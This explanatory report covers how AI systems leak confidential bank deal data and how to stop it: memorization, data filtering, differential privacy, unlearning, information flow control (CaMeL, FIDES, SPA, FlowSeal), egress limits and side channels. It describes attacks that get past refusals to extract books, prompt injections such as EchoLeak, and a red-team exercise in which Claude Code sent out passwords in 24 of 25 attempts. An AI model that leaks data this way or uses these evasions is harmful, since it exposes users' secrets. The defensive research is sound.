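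The fine-tuning seems to have helped the models recall addresses they had trained on, rather than just guess addresses better from names. Li and colleagues tested this by applying the same fine-tuned adapters to two matched models, only one of which had trained on the target addresses. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in that model and did not rise in the other. The method worked much less well on random pairings, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Even so, a bank should repeat its memorization tests after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds that use harmless data.

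### Books extracted from deployed models

Commercial models come with refusal training and output filters meant to stop them from reciting their training data. Ahmed and colleagues tested these safeguards in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried variants of the instruction with scrambled spelling and capitals until one worked. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly. For the first Harry Potter book, their best runs gave these results:

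| Model | Attempts needed to get past a refusal | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None, as it complied at once | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None, as it complied at once | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. It also shows an extreme case, since most experiments across the eleven copyrighted books tested extracted 10% or less. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, whereas a confidential memo might appear in the training data once or not at all. All four models are now old. Still, the results show that a model's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that it hasn't memorized the text.

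Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuning could bring out even more memorized text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by the paper's measure, with some single passages exceeding 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

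Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the headline percentage. That percentage counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Matches that short can occur by chance or because the summary in the prompt supplied the words. Cooper notes that GPT-4o scored 19% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on computer-generated stories, even though Liu and colleagues reported almost no extraction in that condition.

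Liu and colleagues' own breakdown of matches by length supports much of this criticism. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, the measure covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of that, or roughly 3% of the book, came from matches of at least 50 words. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69% of *Coraline* in matches that long. Liu and colleagues also compared the test books with unrelated books to estimate how often short matches occur by chance, but this doesn't account for words supplied by the summaries. To account for those, Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

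### Filtering the training data

The most direct remedy is to remove the information before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. It used exam-style questions on related but harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability, which it did not measure directly.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a list. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they removed everything the word list flagged. This removed 9.4% of documents in the final phase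 of training, compared with 5.0% when the second stage reviewed the flagged documents, so the list alone discarded a lot of harmless text.

On one version of the exam, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities were unharmed. The filtering also held up against as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

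But when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the context, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An agent with a search tool could find such a paper itself, so filtering the training data does not remove the need to control what an agent reads.

This is partly an advantage for a bank. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and store it in a database that only trusted users can open. The bank could likewise leave its deal files out of training and let the merger team's agent read them when needed. Ordinary access rules would then apply to the files again.

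Files about a takeover may be harder to find and leave out of the training data than dangerous biology, because they have no distinctive vocabulary. The bank can exclude whole deal folders without reading them, but a filter based on a word list would probably miss a calendar entry such as "dinner with Oil B's chairman, bring the numbers". If the bank buys its model from a provider, it has no control over the original training data and has to rely on the provider's account of it.

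### Removing duplicates

Repetition increases memorization, so developers can reduce memorization by deleting repeated text. Removing exact copies is routine, but near-copies are harder to find because a program has to compare each new document with a large and growing collection. *FOLD* (2026) presents a method meant to speed up this comparison.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, showed why near-copies matter. They planted 100-token passages in books, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books, and ran a membership test:

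| What the training data contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies of the passage | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

A common deduplication tool deletes only repeats of at least 50 tokens, so replacing four tokens spread evenly through a passage was enough to get past it. The model in effect combined the overlapping pieces of the altered copies. Researchers found that in a widely used public training set, almost 30% of the repeated passages also had a near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

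A bank's files are full of near-copies. A takeover agreement may go through dozens of drafts, and every reply in an email chain quotes the earlier messages. Deleting all but one version would reduce the risk that a model memorizes the text, but the model could still memorize the remaining version. GPT-2 memorized some text that appeared in only one document.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the trained model. The usual method limits how far each record can move the weights in a single step, then adds random noise to the step. In its pure form, the definition compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one record. For every set S of models that training might produce,

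Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, the record has no effect at all.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a memo was or wasn't in the training data, and then examines the model as closely as possible. The evidence can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. Starting from even odds, the probability of guessing correctly is therefore at most

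e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, barely better than a coin toss, and 88.1% at ε = 2. It holds however much computing power the observer has, and it still holds after fine-tuning, provided the fine-tuning data don't depend on the memo. None of the other remedies offers this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee covers only one record, but a secret may appear in many. If 20 emails mention a takeover and each counts as a record with ε = 0.1, the limit for all 20 is ε = 2, and the observer may be right up to 88.1% of the time. The bank can treat all the documents about a deal as one record, but then it has to add more noise and know which documents belong to the deal.

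Differential privacy also allows a model to learn general patterns. If the bank's clients usually raise their first offer by 15%, a model trained on hundreds of deals can learn this without depending on any one deal, and the pattern would be useful to a rival bidder. The guarantee does not cover anything the agent reads in its context. Practical training methods usually provide a slightly weaker version of the guarantee, which allows a small probability that the limit fails.

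The main drawback is lower quality. Carlini and colleagues noted in their GPT-2 paper that this kind of training takes longer and often reduces accuracy, because the model fails to learn the rarer parts of the data. A bank probably wants to train on its deal files because of their unusual details.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. A bank might need it when a client withdraws permission to use its files. Retraining from scratch without the files would work but is expensive, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing weights.

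O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted topic. On ordinary questions, it suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. But its effect soon wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, so a customer could undo it by accident when fine-tuning the model for another purpose.

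Li and colleagues' experiment with email addresses was more encouraging. Their attack recovered much less from a model that had undergone a different unlearning method, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable. This was a weaker test, though, because the attacker had none of the true addresses. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning attacks can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. A bank that has to prove it has removed a client's data should not rely on unlearning alone.

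Circuit breaking did have one advantage over filtering, in that it stopped models from answering questions about the biology even when the answer was in their context. Models with both protections resisted most attacks better than models with only one, but none resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with a supplied text.

Adapters make it simpler to remove a client's data. The bank can leave the shared model unchanged, train a separate adapter on each client's files, and load it only for work on that client. It would then store the adapter under the same access rules as the files. When the client leaves, the bank deletes the adapter and with it everything it memorized, although copies of the adapter's earlier output may remain elsewhere.

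### What a filter can miss

A filter that checks documents one at a time can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough hints for a model to infer it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without having the distances in their context or writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

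At the bank, the hints might be flights to the target's home town, an invoice for a data room and a lawyer's blocked-out calendar. The experiments made the task easier for the model by supplying many examples that all pointed to one hidden fact. Even then, the results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated facts. The danger is probably greatest when the bank fine-tunes on a narrow set of records from a single deal team, where hints about one deal are most concentrated.

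Training data can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. This training raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to about 60% of the time. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

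The effect appeared when the two models started from the same weights and generally disappeared when they came from different families. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models share a starting point, a small training step that makes the second imitate the first on any text also moves the second model's weights in the direction the first's have moved. A filter that reads the numbers finds nothing, because their effect depends on the weights of the model that trains on them.

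Cloud and colleagues transmitted preferences and general tendencies, not specific facts such as the price of a takeover bid. The Enron experiment comes closer to a leak of facts, since fine-tuning on made-up addresses for other people helped the model recall real ones, but the real addresses were already in its weights. Until someone tests whether specific facts can pass between models this way, a bank should avoid training a model for its traders on the output of a model from the same family that was trained on deal files, even if that output is only numbers.

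## Controlling what an agent sends out

A banker working on a takeover asks an agent to deal with the day's unanswered emails. One is from the client's lawyers, who need the offer price. Another is from a trader who wants to rearrange lunch. The agent must read the deal papers to answer the lawyers, so the price may still be in its context when it writes to the trader. A filter such as AirGapAgent can hold back information that isn't needed for a task, but it would have to let the price through here because the agent needs it to answer the lawyers.

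The bank therefore has to control what the agent sends and to whom. It can tell the model to consider whether each recipient should have each fact, or have a program outside the model check every message before it is sent.

### Leaving the decision to the model

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested how well instructions stop an agent from revealing one person's private information, such as a medical diagnosis, when another person tries to obtain it. They ran 105 simulated scenarios, using instructions from an earlier project in which models had repeatedly attacked a set of rules and rewritten them to stop the attacks. The rules told the agent to check who was asking, request consent from the person concerned, and wait for a direct reply.

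The agent leaked only 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items under the earlier project's own attacks. Shim and colleagues devised three new kinds of attack, none of which tampered with the agent's tools. One presented the disclosure as a contribution to shared work. Another drew the facts out through the agent's edits, without the agent writing anything sensitive. The third kept the request in one channel and the disclosure in another. These attacks raised leakage to 43.8–75.6%.

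The rules applied when someone requested information, and the model had to decide whether a task involved such a request. In one case, it concluded that the task was internal coordination and that the consent procedure didn't apply. An attacker who keeps the model from recognising a request doesn't have to defeat the later checks. With a simpler version of the rules, the model leaked less under all three new attacks (13.3–54.7%), so refining the rules against known attacks had made them weaker against unfamiliar ones.

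Newer models are harder to manipulate, but an attacker can try many times. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark of such attacks, but the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt.

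### How information flow control works

With information flow control, a program outside the model decides what the agent can send. The program labels data by sensitivity, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before anything leaves. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see them, has written because he is curious about them.

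1. Label the source. Each email gets a list of the people who may read it, taken from its sender and recipients. The label on Priya's email is {Alex, Priya}, and the label on Marco's is {Alex, Marco}.
2. Combine labels when data mix. Text based on both emails may go only to people who may read both. The combined label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.
3. Carry the label through tool calls. If the agent saves its draft to a file or passes it to a translation tool, the result keeps the label {Alex}.
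4. Check the label at release. Before the email tool runs, the program compares the recipients with the label. Marco is not on the list, so the program stops the message.
5. Declassify where authorized. Declassification is an authorized decision to release restricted information. The program can show Alex what the agent wants to send and to whom, and Alex can approve it.

If Priya had copied Marco in, the combined label would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply without asking. In general, if a message draws on sources x₁ to xₙ, the program lets it go to a set of recipients R only if

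R ⊆ readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

This check does not depend on the message's wording, so it can also stop the ordinary-looking share order that a text filter would miss. The order inherits the deal file's label, and the bank can bar its trading tool from receiving deal information.

But a program can't reliably determine which texts in a model's context influenced a given sentence, so the cautious rule is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Under that rule, once Alex's agent has read both emails, it can't even tell Marco that lunch is at one. After a dozen emails, Alex may be the only permitted reader left, a problem researchers call label creep.

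Most systems also keep a second label, for integrity, which records whether data came from a trusted source. If data from several sources is combined, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. The usual rule is that an agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it, which prevents a stranger's email from directing the agent. In an example from Garby and colleagues, the agent uses a separate model to extract a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address is still untrusted afterward.

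Integrity also matters for secrecy, because an outsider should not be able to trigger a declassification. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool lets a message through whenever the agent's context is trusted, even if some recipients aren't on the list of readers, on the grounds that a release nobody manipulated is probably intentional. This is too permissive for an information barrier, because agents overshared without any attacker in the office tasks of Fu and colleagues. A bank should check both the integrity label and the list of readers every time, and have a named person decide on exceptions.

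### CaMeL, FIDES and SPA

Three recent systems reduce label creep by keeping sensitive or untrusted data away from the model that plans the work.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, uses two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models divide the work. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads emails and documents, has no tools, and returns values such as a name or a summary. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call. Hidden instructions in an email can corrupt a value but can't change the plan.

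For Alex's inbox, the plan might be to have the second model draft each reply using only the email it answers. The reply to Marco would then have the label {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could send it. CaMeL can do this because it labels individual values instead of the whole context.

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies only when the call is about to happen, so an agent may spend an hour gathering and summarising documents before the interpreter blocks the agent from sending the result. CaMeL can't then form a better plan, so the work is lost. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan could break a policy, the checker produces an example of how, and the planning model uses it to revise the plan. The checker handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

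Labels also have to stay on the data when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that text from a document can end up in one agent's instructions to the next if each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. The paper extends CaMeL to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels on the data.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model see some tool results and change its plan as it works. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a placeholder name. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the contents. To get information about the contents, it can query an isolated second model and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no.

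Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Without checks, 152 prompt injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The share of tasks completed, with no attack under way, was as follows:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
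|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks lowered the ordinary agent's task completion rate, and FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of that loss on average. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led the ordinary agent by 16 points. Some of the remaining failures happened because GPT-4o confused the placeholders, which current models would probably do less often. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

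The choice of policy can matter as much as the system that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES policy with one based on where each piece of data came from. Attacks rarely succeeded under either policy (0.6% and 0.9% of the time), but agents completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the other. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, agents completed 83.7% of tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

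*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) is the strictest of the three systems. Its planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A program then follows the labels through the whole plan and either rejects it or runs it exactly as written. SPA also keeps the labels on saved results. If an agent stores an invoice on Monday and the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday, the invoice still counts as untrusted, and the planning model sees a description of it but not its contents.

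Turning on the label checks cut SPA's success on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0% of tasks. In a version of the benchmark that spread each task over several requests, success fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks brought little measurable benefit. Without them, only 0.4% of attacks on the single-request tasks succeeded, because the planning model never read the hostile text. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of threats that lie dormant in saved data, which is where the labels should help most.

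SPA never lets the model revise a rejected plan, because the model might keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. Nikolaou and colleagues do allow revision. This seems reasonable, because the model revises the plan before any tool has run, and so before the agent has read an outsider's text. The main remaining danger is that the model finds a gap in the policy. A bank that trusts its policies could allow a few revisions and probably recover some of the lost work.

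None of these results measures how much keeping deal secrets from a trader would reduce an agent's performance. SPA's losses came mainly from integrity checks, which stop outside data from driving the agent's actions. In its tests, FIDES also hid data only because they were untrusted, not because they were secret. A bank would have to measure how much confidentiality checks reduce performance on its own tasks.

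In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft and GitHub have also added an experimental version to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, though it doesn't yet cover all of the agent's tools.

### FlowSeal

After showing that the written rules could be broken, Shim and colleagues built a defence called FlowSeal. It uses a register that lists each protected record's owner and permitted recipients. A program intercepts every tool call that would write or share something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to known bad ones. For anyone else, it sends the draft and the relevant protected records to a separate language model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so the person asking for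 the information can't try to persuade it directly.

Across eight kinds of attack, including the three new ones, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. The simpler set of rules completed 75.9%, the most of any instruction-based defence, but had leaked up to 54.7% under the new attacks. On these tasks, FlowSeal was both safer and more useful than the strict rules, which completed only 44.7%.

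Shim and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of FlowSeal one at a time, using the attack that presents disclosure as shared work:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No explanation of the system for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Separate model replaced by "always safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
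| Separate model replaced by "always blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

FlowSeal still depends on a model's judgment, as the last two rows show. Fixed code guarantees that the check happens, but the separate model judges what the draft reveals. The paper therefore proves that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if that model wrongly answers "safe".

Guaranteeing that the check happens is still useful. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with a defence that asks a model about each disclosure but only advises the agent. Under one of the new attacks, the advisory defence leaked 34.7% of sensitive items and FlowSeal leaked none. Shim and colleagues did not test FlowSeal against FIDES, so it isn't clear which would do better. They describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model, but Costa and colleagues describe a program that checks every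 tool call.

The 72.4% figure also leaves out a large drawback, because the ordinary tasks were designed to require no protected information. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate need for the records and the records' owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of these disclosures, compared with 61–86% for the instruction-based defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. This result matters more to a bank than the 72.4% figure, since bankers routinely send confidential information to lawyers and lenders. Adding the lawyers to the trusted list would help, but FlowSeal doesn't check what trusted recipients receive, so the agent could send Oil A's plans to Oil B's lawyers. To prevent this, the bank would need to authorise recipients for each record.

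### Egress control

An agent that can run code or browse the web may have ways to send data that no labelled tool covers. Egress control limits where a system can send data, whatever the data are. Anthropic describes how such limits worked, and sometimes failed, in its products. Its account is more credible than most vendors' descriptions of their security because much of it is about the company's own mistakes.

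In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instructions that looked routine but included a request to send stored passwords to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had little to detect because the request came from the authorised user. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have helped, either by blocking the outgoing traffic or by keeping the passwords where the agent couldn't read them.

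In another case, egress control worked as designed but failed to protect the user's data. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's own. It could contact only approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to that service under an attacker's account. The egress control allowed the upload because the service was on the approved list.

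Anthropic now runs a program inside the virtual machine that rejects requests made with anyone else's credentials. Anthropic also draws a broader lesson, that approving a destination approves everything an agent can do there. A bank that lets its agents use a popular file-sharing service may also be letting them share files with every other customer of that service.

A program that Anthropic had written itself to check destinations let the documents through. The standard components around it, which many companies have used and attacked for years, held up. Anthropic advises builders to be wary of custom parts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the custom program had the harder job of telling legitimate traffic from illegitimate. But any bank that builds a barrier will have to write a similar program, and should test it more thoroughly than any other part.

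Sealing the agent inside a virtual machine also hid its activity from the security software that companies run on employees' computers to spot suspicious behaviour. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Logs can also fail to reveal a problem, because when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through an approved tool, the log records a successful, authorised request.

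In 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a similar flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies were already using. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and put information from those documents into a web address that the employee's browser would load without a click. Microsoft had restricted which sites the browser could contact, but the researchers found a way around this through an approved Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

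Microsoft now suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that a label check would keep secrets out of them. The EchoLeak attack used an approved site, so the check would also have to cover links to approved sites.

### What labels miss

Label checks can fail when labels are wrong or missing. In one of Shim and colleagues' tests, FlowSeal released a detail about someone's health because nobody had registered it as protected. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, which can leave out people with whom it was properly shared. GitHub labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, which would be wrong if an outsider had contributed to it. If a bank labeled the merger team's folder but not the team's calendars, a calendar entry such as "dinner with Oil B's chairman" would be open to anyone.

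A correct label can also be lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending email. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would deliver any document to anyone.

A second weakness is that someone has to approve the releases the work requires, and may do so without reading them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. A bank should ask for approval only when information would reach someone new, and should show the approver exactly who that is.

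FIDES offers a way to release less information, such as a yes-or-no answer instead of the full text. The answer carries only one bit, so a policy can let the agent act on it even when the agent may not act on the full text. This works well against prompt injection, because an attacker can do little with one bit, but it is less effective at protecting secrets. To a trader, the answer to "Is the bank advising on a bid for this company?" is the whole secret. Repeated answers also reveal more, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, enough to identify one price among a million. A bank that allows limited answers therefore has to restrict the questions and count them.

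Facts that an agent's choices reveal are the hardest to control. Suppose an agent checks the deal files every morning and books a meeting room for the lawyers only if a bid is going ahead. The booking contains nothing from the files, but a trader who can see the room calendar learns about the bid. The deletion attack on FlowSeal's predecessors worked similarly, because the entries the agent left in place revealed which ones were true.

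Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the same sequence of actions is applied to two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, an outsider sees the same results. They don't claim that FIDES prevents the outsider from learning secrets from which sequence the agent chose. A stronger property, noninterference, would cover that, but they consider it too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had read anything secret could, in practice, no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

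SPA goes further than FIDES. If a step in a plan depends on a condition, the step inherits the label of the data in that condition. The room booking would inherit the label of the deal files, and SPA would reject the plan if the calendar were open to traders. The bank would then have to book the room some other way or restrict who can see the calendar. SPA protects only against leaks that the plan makes visible, and neither system covers what an observer could learn from the timing of an agent's actions.

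## Leaks through timing, shared systems and hidden messages

A bank can label every file correctly and check every message, and still leak information across its barrier. The merger team's agent sends requests over a network, usually to a model that other people also use. Someone who can't read the team's data may still be able to see how much traffic the agent produces or how quickly the server answers. Traffic volume and response time are side channels, which reveal information that nobody meant to send. In a covert channel, an agent passes information on purpose, for example by hiding it in the wording of an ordinary email.

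### The size and timing of encrypted replies

Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not their length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Anyone who can observe the traffic, such as an internet provider or another user of the same wireless network, can record the sizes of the pieces and the time between them.

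In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used these sizes to work out the length of each token, then had a language model guess text that matched those lengths. They reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27% and 53%. Several providers responded by padding the pieces or sending tokens in groups, which made the attack ineffective, according to *SkillWatermark* (2026).

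In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to learn only the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies and tested them on 20 wordings left out of training. They scored the classifiers on how well they caught the target conversations without flagging others. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model.

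Conversations about money laundering would be rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they calculated that an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. But if the observer tries to catch half of them, the projected share of flags that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% for several of these models. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would produce that drop, so "no false alarms" seems to mean that none turned up in a test of roughly that size. Such a test is too small to show that the false alarm rate is as low as one in 10,000.

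They also measured three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which resisted the fixes more than most models:

| Fix | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Insert dummy pieces | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before any provider had responded to their warning. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) states that random padding has reduced the attack on the company's Azure service to the point where it is no longer a practical risk. Microsoft was judging its own fix, and a score of 92.9% still looks high, but the claim could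 be right. The classifier got that score in a test where nearly half the conversations were on the topic, and it could raise far too many false alarms in ordinary traffic.

Teams of agents produce recognisable traffic too. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. A classifier using only the size and timing of the traffic identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six kinds of prompt it was given 76.7% of the time. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy, and the tasks remained detectable from one agent's traffic alone.

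These figures are probably higher than an observer could achieve against a bank. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open models on their own server, used only ten prompts of each kind, and always had the classifier choose from a list that contained the right answer. Still, one of the ten tasks was contract analysis, and an observer who noticed a bank's agents starting to analyse contracts late every evening might reasonably suspect a deal.

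Microsoft suggests that worried users turn off streaming, so that each reply arrives whole. A person then has to wait for the text, but an agent working alone loses little, because nobody is reading along. An observer can still see the total size of the reply and how long it took.

Companies can also use traffic patterns for their own monitoring. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for using agents' encrypted traffic to audit what they do. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a system that identified which agent had produced a traffic recording, with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 is perfect). Such a system needs training for each agent and provider, and it can't identify which employee was using the agent.

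### Faster answers from a shared cache

Before it replies, a model computes a set of intermediate numbers for every token in the prompt. The numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store the numbers for that text and reuse them for the second prompt. This store, called a prompt cache, makes replies start sooner and saves money. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI charged 90% less for reused text with its GPT-5 models.

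If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters. The researchers compared the second account's response time for that prompt with its response times for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

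Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of these shared a cache among all their customers. Using reply times to tell reused prompts from new ones gave an average precision of about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Average precision fell towards 0.5 when the prompts were short or when less of the opening matched an earlier prompt.

Gu and colleagues could not use this signal to read another customer's prompt. They would have had to guess the prompt one token at a time, and they couldn't reliably detect a match that was only one token longer. Repeating the measurement didn't help much, because sending a guess stores it in the cache, which makes the next reply fast whether or not anyone else sent that text. They thought an attack might be easier if the observer already knew most of the prompt, for example because it was a standard form with a few blanks. A bank's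 deal memos could well follow such a form.

The simplest complete fix is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep much of the benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Providers can also delay replies that use the cache until they take as long as the others. Users then lose the extra speed, but the provider still saves computing time. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

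In the 2024 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic each cached chat model prompts across users in the same organisation, as their documentation said. If a whole bank has one account, a trader's agent can therefore get a faster reply because of something the bank's merger team sent. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company with this problem set up separate organisations for different groups of employees.

A bank could accidentally undo that separation by connecting through an intermediary. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, which kept customers' caches apart when customers connected directly. Fahey then connected through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers under its own credentials. OpenRouter's customers looked like one organisation to the providers, so the customers ended up sharing caches. Groq's replies to a second customer indicated reused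 text every time, so the observer didn't need to measure speed. OpenAI's replies indicated it in 4.8% of requests. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

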